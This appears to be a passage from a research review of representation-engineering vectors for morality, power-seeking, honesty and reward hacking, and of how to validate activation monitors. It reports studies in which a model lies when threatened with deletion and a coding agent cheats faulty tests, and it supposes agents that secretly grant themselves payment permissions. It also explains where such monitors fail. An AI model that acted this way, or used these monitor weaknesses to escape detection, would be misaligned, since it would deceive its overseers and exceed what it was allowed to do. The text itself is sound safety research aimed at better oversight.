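The concept templates rule out an assigned role, but they can't show whether a vector tracks a scenario's words, what the scenario describes or the model's judgement of it. For morality, researchers could partly separate description from judgement by using scenarios where the model's verdict differs from the human label. A vector that still followed the label would be tracking what people condemn rather than what the model condemns. This test is harder to apply to power, because how much power a minister has is mostly a matter of fact, so the model and the human label have less room to differ.

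The function templates can't separate the role from the words that assign it, or from the description of a person in those words. None of the four templates changes the model's inclination while holding the role fixed.

### The case for function templates

Zou and colleagues nevertheless prefer the function templates for tracking inclination. They support this with example readings from a single model and don't report a quantitative comparison with the concept vectors. Their reasoning is plausible, though, because writing as an ambitious person requires a model to do more than recognise ambition.

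The template may not make the model act at all. For honesty, where the group described the extraction in most detail, the researchers inserted true statements as the model's replies. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so the reply was true even when the model had been told to be dishonest. The resulting vector distinguished the two conditions in new examples with over 90% accuracy, but it could have done this by capturing which instruction came before the statement.

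The same problem affects power-seeking. One chat model might expand its own permissions whenever it could, while another never would. If both follow instructions well, both can write as an ambitious or a docile person on request. The function template compares a model following one role instruction with the same model following another, so it could produce an equally accurate vector for both models. Accuracy on instructed text would therefore not reveal which model was dangerous.

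Scores without an assigned role might distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one. Suppose both models average −3 when playing a docile person and +3 when playing an ambitious one. If the harmless model averages −2 with no role and the dangerous one averages +1, the vector captures something relevant to their ordinary conduct. Removing the role also changes the wording of the prompt, so the comparison would need several neutral prompts.

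The best evidence for the function approach comes from cases where the model had a reason to lie but nobody told it how to behave. Zou and colleagues applied the honesty vector to such scenarios. In one, a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook must report a grade. The model first said it would admit to a D-minus. When the user asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B-plus and the dishonesty score rose, which obedience to an instruction to lie can't explain.

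What the text describes can still explain the detector's response. The second reply contains the sentence "This is a lie", and the detector also responded in the honest reply, at the words "say that I did better", where the model was explaining why it would not lie. Zou and colleagues concluded that the detector also picks up thoughts about lying. A power detector with the same weakness would respond when an agent explains why it is turning down a promotion. The immorality vector's false alarm on the harmless words "use the gun" suggests that it has a similar weakness.

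Monitoring for assigned roles is useful because an agent playing a ruthless executive with real access to the payment system can do as much damage as one that is itself inclined to seek power. The distinction between role and inclination still matters in practice, because a role detector would also raise alarms over fiction and could miss a model that seeks power when nothing in its context resembles an instruction to be ambitious.

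Role instructions are still used. In 2026, Braun listed a dataset named "power-seeking-inclination" whose positive instruction is to respond as someone who "actively seeks to maximize their power and influence". The opposite instruction describes someone who values humility and believes that too much power leads to harm or corruption. This pair improves on the docile person of 2023 because it contrasts two views about power rather than ambition with submissiveness, but it still tells the model which view to express.

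The exact wording of such instructions can change the resulting direction a great deal. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied directions for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. The study paired six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, which gave 36 contrasts around identical task text. In ten open models, two difference-in-means directions from the same contrast had a cosine of 0.9995 when they came from separate halves of the tasks. Two directions from different contrasts had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variance in direction was common to all the wordings.

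The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and power-seeking vectors may behave differently. But these results show that a vector can be almost perfectly stable when the stimuli change and still depend heavily on the particular pair of instructions. Zou and colleagues used one such pair, "ambitious, power-seeking" and "docile, power-aversive", and report no vectors from other descriptions of the same two characters. The common part in Noël's data was well above zero, so averaging over many pairs of instructions would probably bring a power-seeking vector closer to whatever the pairs share.

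### Having sought power and being about to seek it

In the blog post *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an honesty vector detects whether the model represents the text as containing lies, perhaps at that position in the text. "I have already lied" and "I am about to lie" are different properties, and a vector for one need not detect the other. Adding the vector might make a model lie because it would process the text as if it already contained lies and continue in the same way, much as it would after a prompt full of lies.

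The same argument applies to power. Suppose an agent does routine work for ten steps, gives itself administrator rights at step 11, and then goes back to routine work. Activation along a vector for "I have already taken power" would be low until step 11 and high afterwards, even during the routine work. Activation along a vector for "I am about to take power" would rise at step 10 or earlier. Only the second vector would let a developer stop the agent before it took the rights, but the first would help with finding and undoing the damage.

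The 2023 extraction favours vectors that detect power-seeking already present in the text over vectors that predict it. In the function templates, the instruction to be ambitious comes before every activation that the researchers collect, so the context always contains evidence of ambition. The scenarios behind the concept vector describe power that someone already has or uses. Neither set of stimuli includes a case where the model is about to seek power but the text doesn't yet show any sign of it.

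The two properties will often occur together, because a model that has taken control once may well do so again. A test that separates them needs first offences, where nothing in the earlier text suggests ambition, and reversals, where an agent that has taken control is about to give it back. Greenblatt says his account of what the vector detects is a guess, and he reports no experiment. He also thinks it plausible that simple classifiers on activations could detect bad behaviour that other methods miss, so he is objecting to what this particular contrast establishes.

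### The model or a character

Even a vector that responded at the right moment might be tracking another agent's motives instead of the model's. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument about knowledge. They expect capable models to simulate other agents' beliefs because this helps predict text. A model trained on internet text can predict a post better if it represents the beliefs associated with the writer's political group, culture or superstitions. Such beliefs are about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so a method that searches for consistent beliefs may find a character's instead. The direction that followed Alice's opinion is an example, if it represented her opinion and not just matching words.

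Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few such sets of beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because language models can represent many features and representing the beliefs of many agents would be useful to them. They present this as a hypothesis about future methods, and their experiments don't settle it.

The problem is probably worse for motives than for factual beliefs. Researchers can look up whether cats are mammals, so they can sometimes detect that a probe is reporting a character's mistaken belief because its output is wrong. There is no such answer for whether a model wants to run the company, so researchers can only observe what the model does over many tasks without an assigned role and use that as an imperfect label.

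The function templates compare two simulated characters by design, so whether the resulting vector measures anything about the model itself depends on how the model produces its ordinary behaviour. If the helpful assistant is a character that the model learned in training, the model may represent the assistant's motives along the same directions as any other character's. A vector extracted from role-play would then work on the assistant too, but researchers would still need to tell whether a high score reflects the assistant or a villain in a story it is writing. If the model's ordinary behaviour depends on something else, the vector could miss a real inclination.

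### A threat instead of a role

One way to avoid role instructions is to give the model a reason to misbehave and let it choose. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) did this in *When Thinking LLMs Lie* with QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave the model a statement, such as one about where Nestlé has its headquarters, and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In the threat condition, they warned the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. The neutral condition contained no threat. Under threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time in every category of statement.

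In a plot of layer 46 activations along their principal components, threat prompts separated from neutral ones, and true statements separated from false ones. The model's activations therefore distinguish the situation it is in from the facts it has to report, as a monitor needs them to.

The deception vector only partly uses this separation. Wang and colleagues took the first principal component of the differences between the threat and neutral activations for the same statement. Much of the statement's content should cancel, leaving whatever distinguishes the prompts, which includes the prospect of deletion and the words "lie" and "truth" as well as the decision to lie. They subtracted in the same order each time, so the result also depends on whether their routine centred the differences.

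Their vectors detected deception with 89% accuracy, but a detector that only recognised the threat prompt might do as well. The test used that prompt and a permissive one, which told the model it could choose to lie or be honest. In their baseline measurement, the model never lied under the permissive prompt. If the test used both prompts equally often, a threat detector would be right about every permissive case and every threatened case in which the model lied. Its accuracy would be 80% if the model lied in 60% of threatened cases, and 89% if it lied in 78%. A better test would compare lies with honest answers under the same threat, which the design allows because the model sometimes told the truth when threatened.

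When Wang and colleagues added the vector to the model's activations under the permissive prompt, the rate of lying rose from zero to 40%. In the one example they print, the model's reasoning ends with the conclusion that the user wants it to lie and that it must therefore do so. A single example is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if the vector represented being told to lie. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't fully separate deception from the effect of the prompt's framing.

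A second experiment shows that a model can deceive even when instructed to be honest. The model played professionals with a guilty secret, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and another language model scored its answers for deceit. The average score was 0.70 when the prompt let the model choose whether to lie, and 0.53 when the prompt told it to be honest. In one answer, the model had been told to be honest as the guard, but it blamed gaps in the system when asked why inmates were getting drugs. A researcher who labelled activations by instruction would count this answer as honest.

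### Hacking and declining to hack

Researchers can also label what a model does of its own accord. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a test without doing what the designers intended. They used 103 long transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, working as a programming agent. Some tasks had deliberately faulty tests that the agent could pass only by cheating. Of the 103 transcripts, 42 ended in a successful hack. Another language model labelled sentence-length segments as hacking, explicitly declining to hack, or neither.

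For each transcript with hacking segments, the researchers averaged the activations over those segments and subtracted the average over the transcript's other reasoning segments. They averaged these differences across transcripts to get a hack vector, and used the same procedure to get a decline vector. Each subtraction uses a single transcript, so the effects of the programming problem and the general setting largely cancel. The prompts didn't assign the agent the role of a cheat or an honest programmer, so the contrast reflects what the agent did on its own.

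The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, although they represent opposite decisions. Meek and colleagues suggest that the shared component comes from reaching a decision, since the hacking and declining segments both tend to occur late in the agent's reasoning, shortly before it acts. To check this, they took stretches of reasoning with no hacking or declining and compared tokens near the end of each stretch with tokens far from the end. The resulting "approach to action" direction had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shared component.

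At a cosine of 0.35, the hack vector lies 35 degrees from the shared direction and 55 degrees from the direction that separates hacking from declining. A monitor trained to tell hacking from ordinary reasoning would therefore respond strongly to a component that is also present when the agent decides to be honest. The shared component has a cosine of 0.63 with the approach to action, which leaves about 60% of its squared length unexplained. Some of the rest may reflect subject matter, because an agent that declines to cheat is also writing about cheating. A tool that translates directions into words gave "fake" and "workaround" among its top results for the shared component.

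Subtracting the normalised decline vector from the normalised hack vector removes the shared component. Of the contrasts discussed here, this one comes closest to isolating an inclination, and researchers could build the same kind of contrast for power. They would need transcripts in which an agent has the chance to extend its permissions and sometimes takes it and sometimes turns it down. The only character in the 2023 contrasts who considers power and refuses it is the docile one, whom the instruction makes averse to power from the start.

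This design still leaves some ambiguity. For a separate steering method, Meek and colleagues checked the hacking labels a second time because some segments only discussed a hack that the agent might later reject. The words closest to the hacking end of their final direction included "trick", "sinister" and "cunning", which suggests that the direction partly reflects a description or judgement of deceit. When they added the direction while the model wrote short stories, the protagonists lied more often. As the argument about simulated characters would predict, the direction therefore isn't specific to the agent's own conduct.

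In the transcripts, scores along the final direction fluctuated sharply before the agent announced or carried out a hack, and the highest score within a stretch of reasoning was a better warning than the average. Meek and colleagues conclude that monitoring can generally detect hacking before the harmful action. But an agent often writes out its plan before it edits a file, so some of these warnings may be responses to a hack that the text has already described. Spikes before any mention of the plan are more relevant to Greenblatt's distinction.

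### A two-by-two test

A simpler experiment could show how much a power vector depends on talk about power. It would independently vary whether the text mentions power and whether the writer seeks or declines it. Here is one invented set of sentences for the accounting agent.

| | Power sought | Power declined |
|---|---|---|
| Power mentioned | "I want the power to approve payments, so I'm taking control of the account." | "I don't want the power to approve payments, so I'm not taking control of the account." |
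| Power not mentioned | "I've added my name to the list of people who sign off payments." | "I've left the list of people who sign off payments as it was." |

Each hypothesis about the vector predicts a pattern of scores, with 1 for high and 0 for low.

| What the vector tracks | Mentioned, sought | Mentioned, declined | Not mentioned, sought | Not mentioned, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
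| Power at stake in the scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power that the writer gains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disapproval of the act | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Role, with the same ambitious role throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inclination | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Real vectors will probably give a mixture. Suppose that the four average scores, in the same order, are 2.2, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.2. Mentioning power adds 1.2 on average, and seeking it adds 0.8. An ordinary test that compared only openly ambitious text with neutral text would show a gap of 2.0, and researchers could attribute all of it to power-seeking. A monitor with its threshold at 1.2 would flag the agent when it openly refused power but not when it quietly added its name to the list. With 50 sentences in each cell and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each effect would be about 0.14, so an experiment this small could detect both.

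The test can't separate three of the hypotheses, because they predict the same pattern. To help distinguish them, researchers could change who acts. If the sentences are about Maria, in a document the user has pasted, a vector for described gains or for disapproval should give the same pattern as before, while a vector for the model's own inclination should give four low scores. Researchers could also make the act legitimate, for example by having the agent openly request a permission that its job requires. Disapproval should then disappear, even though the agent still gains power.

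To tell whether a reading reflects a gain in power described in the model's own text or the model's inclination to seek it, researchers would have to take the reading before the text reveals the model's choice. A single prompt isn't enough, because the activation at its last token is the same whichever reply the model goes on to write. Researchers would have to compare many tasks that mention power equally often but lead the model to seek it at different rates, and check whether the scores before the reply predict those rates.

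*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a study of how models represent people's motives, already uses part of this approach. When tested on texts about new events, a probe must separate those with the motive from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.8. Adding an irrelevant sentence must change its average reading by less than 0.2. The probe for the competitive motive must also give an average probability below 0.5 to texts that explicitly deny the motive, which corresponds to the cell where the writer mentions power and declines it. None of these conditions specifically tests for a motive that the text never names, which is how an agent with a reason to hide its aims would probably write.

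## How well the vectors detect morality and power

Zou and colleagues report one accuracy figure each for morality and power, and give one example of monitoring, as evidence that their vectors can detect these concepts in a model's activations. The accuracy figures come from the concept vectors, but the example uses the function vectors, so the figures don't measure how well the monitor works.

### One accuracy figure per concept

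The figures fill a single row of a table in an appendix.

| Probability | Risk | Morality | Utility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.6% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 81.0% | 72.5% |

All five scores are well above 50%, the chance rate for picking the higher of two scenarios. Power has the lowest score by 8.5 points. If the researchers scored power on pairs, its vector misranked more than one pair in four.

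The order of the concepts is hard to interpret because the test sets probably differ in difficulty. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the probability scenarios in sets of four, from highly likely to highly unlikely, and two scenarios from opposite ends of a set are easy to rank. The power pairs may have had smaller gaps. Power's low figure could also be because the model represents power less clearly, or because a single direction can't cover all ten kinds of power. The group doesn't report separate results for each kind.

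The table also doesn't identify the model, which was probably LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The group used that model for its main utility test and reports a similar accuracy for it elsewhere (80.4%, against 81.0% here). The group gives neither error bars nor the number of test scenarios. With 200 test pairs, the standard error of the power figure would be about 3 percentage points, and the four-point gap between morality and utility could easily be noise. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. Using different stimuli would add more variation, as it did in the group's TruthfulQA tests. Even so, sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 72.5% and chance.

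Accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. For probability and risk, the researchers tested pairs and counted how often the right scenario scored higher. They don't specify the rule for morality, where the labels apply to single scenarios. Suppose the scores of acceptable and wrong acts are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are d standard deviations apart. The difference between the scores of one acceptable and one wrong act then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so comparing the two gives the right answer with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Judging one scenario at a time, with a threshold halfway between the averages, gives the right answer with probability Φ(d/2), which is lower.

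For morality, an accuracy of 85% on pairs implies d = 1.47, which corresponds to only 77% on single scenarios. For power, 72.5% on pairs implies d = 0.85 and 66% on single scenarios. A monitor has to judge single texts, so if the published figures come from pairs, they overstate how accurate the vectors would be in a monitor.

### Missing baselines

An accuracy of 85% means little unless we know how well simpler methods do on the same scenarios. Zou and colleagues cite the same table as evidence that the vectors for probability and risk often beat asking the model directly, especially in smaller models. The table can't support this claim because it has no baseline and doesn't compare models.

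For utility, the group published a comparison between the vector and a baseline that asks the model to rate the happiness in each scenario in words. The comparison was part of its experiment on misleading suggestions from the user, and the vector's readings came from the last token.

| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Asking, plain prompt | Vector, plain prompt | Asking, misleading prompt | Vector, misleading prompt |
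|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 80.3% | 79.2% | 57.7% | 67.8% |
| 13 billion parameters | 78.7% | 80.4% | 66.6% | 71.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | 83.9% | 79.4% | 73.3% | 73.5% |

With plain prompts, the vector was slightly less accurate than asking the model at 7 billion parameters, slightly more accurate at 13 billion, and clearly less accurate in the largest model. When the user suggested an answer, the vector did better in all three models, but its lead shrank from 10 points in the smallest to almost nothing in the largest. Reading the activation at the word "happiness" instead kept accuracy at 79.1% in the largest model under a misleading prompt, a real improvement over asking. This isn't possible with the published morality and power prompts, because they have no word for the concept after the scenario.

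If morality and power behave like utility, asking the model directly would have come close to or exceeded the published accuracies. The group doesn't report that test.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a word-averaging classifier on labelled data, and it scored 62.9% on Commonsense Morality. The morality vector scored 85.0%, so it probably captures more than which words appear in a scenario, though the comparison is rough and the two tests may have used different scenarios. There is no text-only comparison for power, and a classifier that looked only for mentions of generals and chief executives might do quite well.

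### The monitoring example

In Zou and colleagues' monitoring example, the indicators for immorality and power-seeking both rise when Vicuna-33B-Uncensored considers threatening or harming children with a firearm to get money. The researchers say such acts involve both immorality and coercive power.

For that reason, the example can't show that the two indicators measure different things. A single detector for violence would have responded in the same place. A better demonstration would include an immoral act that brings little power, such as reading a friend's diary, and an acceptable act that brings a lot, such as winning an election. The first should raise only the immorality indicator and the second only the power-seeking one.

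The immorality indicator gave a false alarm on the phrase "use the gun", which led Zou and colleagues to doubt that the indicator reliably tracks intent. They suggest this happened because the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour. They don't mention whether the power-seeking indicator responded to the same words.

This false alarm is more informative than the successful detection. When a model plans to threaten children, its words, what it describes and its intent are all harmful, so a detector for any of them would succeed. In the false alarm the three differed, and the indicator responded to the words. But this is only one case, and Zou and colleagues don't report how many outputs they examined or what reading would count as an alarm, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate.

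"Representation Engineering" recommends function vectors for tracking what a model is inclined to do, but it reports no accuracy for the immorality and power-seeking vectors. It also doesn't report results for the easier test of using the vector to distinguish whether the model received the moral or the immoral instruction. The honesty vector scored over 90% on a test of that kind.

### What would validate a monitor

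Sorting written scenarios is very different from monitoring a model. In the concept tests, the model read text written by someone else, the prompt told it what to consider, and the researchers read one activation at the end. A monitor reads the model's own words as they appear, usually without any question about morality or power, and most of those words are harmless. A model can recognise a theft in a story without having any tendency to steal, so a vector could rank scenarios perfectly and still be useless for monitoring.

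Testing a monitor requires labels for what the model did. For the agent that manages a company's accounts, a researcher could check the system's logs for permissions that the agent gave itself and the task didn't need. These labels don't depend on the agent's description of its actions, so they also cover cases where that description sounds innocent. The test should include cases where the agent took such permissions and cases where it didn't, under the same prompts, since otherwise the monitor may only be detecting differences between prompts. The researcher should also reserve whole tasks for testing and keep them out of the training data, because two steps of one task share most of their wording.

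The researcher then has to fix a threshold on separate data and report how many bad actions it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. Average accuracy does not show how hard it is to catch most bad actions with few false alarms. Assuming normal scores again and treating the published accuracies as pair accuracies, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts would catch about 19% of the wrong acts and 7% of the high-power scenarios. If 100 outputs in 10,000 were bad, the power vector at that threshold would catch about 7 and raise 99 false alarms.

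A monitor that reads every token also has many chances to raise a false alarm in each reply. If each harmless token had a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, a 500-token reply would raise at least one alarm 39% of the time. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but researchers still need to measure false alarms per reply or per task. The harmless test cases should include those most likely to raise false alarms, such as instructions for storing a gun safely, histories of coups, villains in fiction, and replies in which the model explains why it won't do something.

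The last requirement is a text-only baseline, such as a word-counting classifier or another language model that reads the output, given the same text and labels. If the baseline does as well as the reading vector, the developer doesn't need the vector. The most interesting cases are those where the text looks innocent and the baseline is close to chance. If the vector succeeds on these cases, that would be evidence of the advantage Zou and colleagues hoped for, because reading the output would not have been enough.

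### The objection that ordinary probes do as well

Even if a monitor works, it may not need LAT. In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the natural comparison is a linear probe, which researchers already knew well. He expects a probe to read about as well as a LAT vector, and he finds no case in the 2023 paper where probes did poorly and LAT clearly worked.

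His main evidence is Zou and colleagues' comparison of methods for utility, in which logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately. He warns that a single experiment is weak evidence and says he isn't sure what they were comparing, since they describe all the methods as versions of LAT. According to their appendix, the principal-component method in this comparison used the activations themselves, not differences between pairs, so the experiment didn't test the paired procedure against a probe. Zou and colleagues also report that difference in means, which needs labels, performed best overall across classification, steering and removal.

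One reply to the objection is that LAT can work without labels, may need fewer examples, and produces vectors that can also change a model's behaviour, which a probe's usually can't. Greenblatt credits the group with showing in more cases than before that labels aren't always necessary, and he thinks LAT may well need less data. But he doubts that needing less data matters much for monitoring, and he points out that the unlabelled method needs a dataset in which the target concept is the main thing that varies. Building such a dataset takes about as much knowledge as labelling one. He also guesses that a vector's ability to steer the model makes it at best moderately more trustworthy as a detector.

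The objection is hard to answer for morality and power because labels or rankings already existed for both, so a researcher could have trained a probe on the same scenarios in minutes. The published accuracies don't show whether a probe would have done better than the reading vectors.

### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

Two years later, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison of methods for detecting and steering concepts. It tested them on two chat models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using activations from two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. The test texts included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

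The table shows the average AUROC over all concepts. The last column isn't from the paper. It converts each average into the share of positive texts that a threshold would catch while flagging 1% of negative ones, again assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups.

| Method | What it reads | Mean AUROC | Range over four layers | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
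| Difference in means | Activations | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 | 46% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 | 45% |
| Asking another language model | Text | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 | 40% |
| Word counts | Text | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 | 35% |
| LAT | Activations | 0.712 | 0.572–0.809 | 6% |
| First principal component of positive texts | Activations | 0.652 | 0.559–0.714 | 4% |

The results only partly support Greenblatt's expectation about probes. Probes did far better than LAT but only as well as the best simple method, as the difference between the top two methods is not statistically significant. Just as important for monitoring, a classifier that counted words, with no access to the model, scored within 0.03 of difference in means and beat LAT by 0.2.

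Wu and colleagues attribute the success of word counts to statistical biases in model-generated text. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a classifier could sometimes succeed by recognising which model wrote a text. The concepts also favour word-based methods because they came from automatic descriptions of features inside the models, which Wu and colleagues say are skewed towards individual tokens. Detecting a hidden motive would be harder, and these results don't predict how well activations would do at it.

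### How AxBench formed its pairs

One can defend LAT by arguing that it works best on pairs that differ only in the target concept, which Zou and colleagues recommended using. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues instead pooled the activations of all tokens from all the training texts and paired them at random. They then scaled the difference within each pair to length one and took the first principal component of these differences. A pair could combine a comma from a recipe with a variable name from a program, so subtracting one activation from the other would cancel almost nothing.

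AxBench also left out the prompt that tells the model to consider the concept. Zou and colleagues found that this prompt made a large difference for utility. It also let them take one activation per text, at a position where the model is about to answer. In AxBench, every token of a positive text counts as positive, so if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, the many tokens that have nothing to do with the bridge count too.

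With pairs like these, the leading component is likely to follow a broad difference between texts, possibly genre. The positive texts for a concept all respond to instructions from one genre, while the ordinary negatives are 70% prose, 15% code and 15% mathematics. For a concept from prose, a detector that responded only to genre would reach an AUROC of 0.65 against those negatives, because it would rank the positive text higher in 30% of comparisons and tie in the rest. Some of LAT's modest success could therefore come from genre. Wu and colleagues also found no significant difference when they fitted LAT to the positive texts alone, which suggests that it made little use of the contrast between texts with and without the concept.

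Vectors that point the wrong way may also have lowered LAT's score. Wu and colleagues describe no step for deciding which end of LAT's direction means "more of the concept", though their code may well choose correctly. When a detector averages its scores over tokens, reversing the vector turns an AUROC of 0.85 into 0.15. If LAT's vectors had an AUROC of 0.85 when pointed the right way, but one in five was reversed, their average would be 0.71, almost exactly the published figure.

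Among the 2023 vectors, the defence works better for the power concept and the two functions than for the morality concept. The first three vectors didn't rely on random pairs, so AxBench is weak evidence about them. The morality vector used random pairs by default, and AxBench is a fair reason to doubt that choice. However, the 85.0% accuracy for morality indicates that random pairs can work much better when the model is prompted about the concept.

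Wu and colleagues also ran a test closer to real monitoring, in which only about 1% of the texts were positive. They measured F1, which combines the share of positives that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, but LAT and the principal-component method did substantially worse. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each method its highest F1, whereas a developer would have to choose one before seeing the results.

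### The survey's count

In the survey by Wehner and colleagues, difference in means came first in six of seven studies, and linear probes usually came second. This doesn't settle the ranking, because AxBench is one of the seven, so the survey and the benchmark aren't independent evidence. The count also combines studies of detection with studies of steering, such as the comparison by Im and Li, which measured how well each vector changed a model's answers.

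A method can be good at detection but bad at steering. In AxBench, for example, probes nearly tied for first place at detection but were worse than LAT at steering. The detection results are more relevant to a developer who wants a monitor, and they favour difference in means and probes about equally.

### Matched pairs of images

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image models, comes closer to testing LAT with well-matched pairs. It compares 16 methods on models that turn a picture into a single list of numbers. Some of its tests pair a random photograph that has a labelled feature with a random one that lacks it. These photographs include faces labelled for 39 attributes and skin lesions labelled for features of how the picture was taken. Other tests pair the same image with and without a watermark or added noise, so the two differ in nothing else.

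| Method | Faces (AUROC) | Skin lesions (AUROC) | Husky–cat watermark (F1) | Church–goldfish watermark (F1) | Shot noise (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| First principal component | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
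| LAT | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The first two rows are linear probes, and they beat difference in means on faces and skin lesions, so the survey's ranking doesn't hold for every kind of data. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that more complex, non-linear classifiers did no better than the linear probes on these two datasets. A usable direction therefore existed, and LAT did poorly because it failed to find it.

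LAT also performed poorly on carefully matched pairs. But Zaigrajew and colleagues always subtracted the negative image from the positive one. If their routine centred these differences, it removed the average effect of the watermark or noise before extracting a direction. The shot-noise result fits this explanation well. LAT scored 0.75, although the noise was so easy to detect that every other method in the table scored 1.00, including the first principal component of the images themselves. Alternating the order within pairs, as the 2023 formula for functions does, might have given a very different result.

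Wrong signs are less likely to explain the result here than in AxBench. If LAT had found good directions for faces but often reversed them, its AUROC would have been high for some attributes and very low for others. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 across the 39 attributes, so most of the values must be close to 0.56.

Removing LAT's direction from watermarked images restored the classifier's accuracy at least as well as any other method in the table, even though that direction barely detected the watermark. A low detection score therefore doesn't prove that a direction is irrelevant to what a model does. LAT did much worse with noise.

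The benchmark also partly supports the argument that LAT needs less data. On faces, LAT and difference in means stopped improving at around 300 examples, while the probes were still improving at 500. But LAT's detection was still poor at that point, and difference in means detected much better with as little data. The 2023 paper had tested LAT on an image model, CLIP, to recognise emotions in drawings of a cartoon character. At the best of 12 layers, accuracy ranged from 60.9% for disgust to 74.2% for happiness.

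### Evidence on newer models

AxBench tests how well methods detect concepts in text, using models from 2024, and SwordBench tests how well they detect visible features in pictures. The results are useful for choosing a method, and they show that LAT is a poor first choice where labels exist. But neither benchmark tests a monitor for immoral or power-seeking behaviour, so such a monitor would still need to be tested on that behaviour.

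Meek and colleagues' work on reward hacking comes closer, because its labels describe what a 2026 model did as a programming agent. Cheating on a faulty test is misbehaviour, but it needn't involve gaining power, so a direction that detects it could miss an agent that quietly extends its own permissions. None of these studies measures how often a morality or power monitor catches such behaviour or raises a false alarm in a model from 2025 or 2026.

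## What changing the model's behaviour adds to the evidence

A vector can sort texts well by tracking information that the model stores but never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Zou and colleagues argue that a reading method deserves more trust if it also allows control, because control provides causal evidence. Suppose that adding a power vector, with everything else unchanged, makes an agent take over a company's payment system more often. That would show that the vector isn't a mere by-product, which correctly ranking scenarios can't show.

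*Representation Without Control* (2026) similarly argues that passing both tests is stronger evidence than passing only one. But both results have to be about the same vector, and the 2023 experiments on behaviour probably don't meet that condition for morality and power.

### Steering and removal for utility

Utility is the only concept for which Zou and colleagues compared vectors on classification, steering and removal. They ran LLaMA-2-Chat-13B on pairs of scenarios from the Utilitarianism task in ETHICS, where one scenario in each pair has higher utility. They built five vectors, using the first principal component of the activations, the centres of two k-means clusters, difference in means, logistic regression, and the words "love" and "hate".

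For the steering test, the researchers cut off 250 test scenarios in the middle. The model then continued each scenario for 40 tokens, once with the vector added to its activations and once with the vector subtracted. A separate sentiment model scored both continuations, and the vector succeeded if the continuation with the vector added scored more positive. A vector that changed the text only at random would succeed about half the time.

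Sentiment is an imperfect substitute for utility. If a scenario breaks off at "I opened the letter from the hospital and", the continuation "smiled at the lovely stationery" may sound more positive than "read that I no longer needed surgery", although the second describes the better outcome. A direction for cheerful wording could therefore pass the test. The test also counts only which continuation scored higher, so a slight change in tone counts as much as a large change in outcome.

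The researchers measured how far accuracy fell when they removed the vector's direction, but they don't specify how they measured accuracy after the removal. If they had scored the scenarios with the removed vector at the same layer, every scenario would have had the same score and every method would have dropped to chance. But accuracy barely fell after they removed the "love" and "hate" direction, so they must have used another direction or a later layer. How much we can learn from a drop in accuracy depends on which they used.

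Logistic regression was best at reading but had little effect when used for steering, and difference in means did best overall. The first principal component and k-means had clear effects in all three tests. This is the 2023 paper's best evidence for the leading component, because the three tests differ and the direction was found without labels, although it was not extracted from paired differences.

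The classification and removal tests would have needed little extra work for morality and power. The steering test would have needed a different judge, because a sentiment model could score a promotion and a holiday as equally happy, even though only the promotion gives the narrator more power.

### Training a model towards a role

For morality and power, the group changed the model by fine-tuning it with Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA). LoRRA addresses a weakness of reading vectors, which push every activation in the same direction whatever the input is. Researchers can instead compute a contrast vector separately for each input, by running the input under two opposed prompts and subtracting one activation from the other. This takes more than three times as much computation whenever the model answers, and LoRRA moves that extra computation to training.

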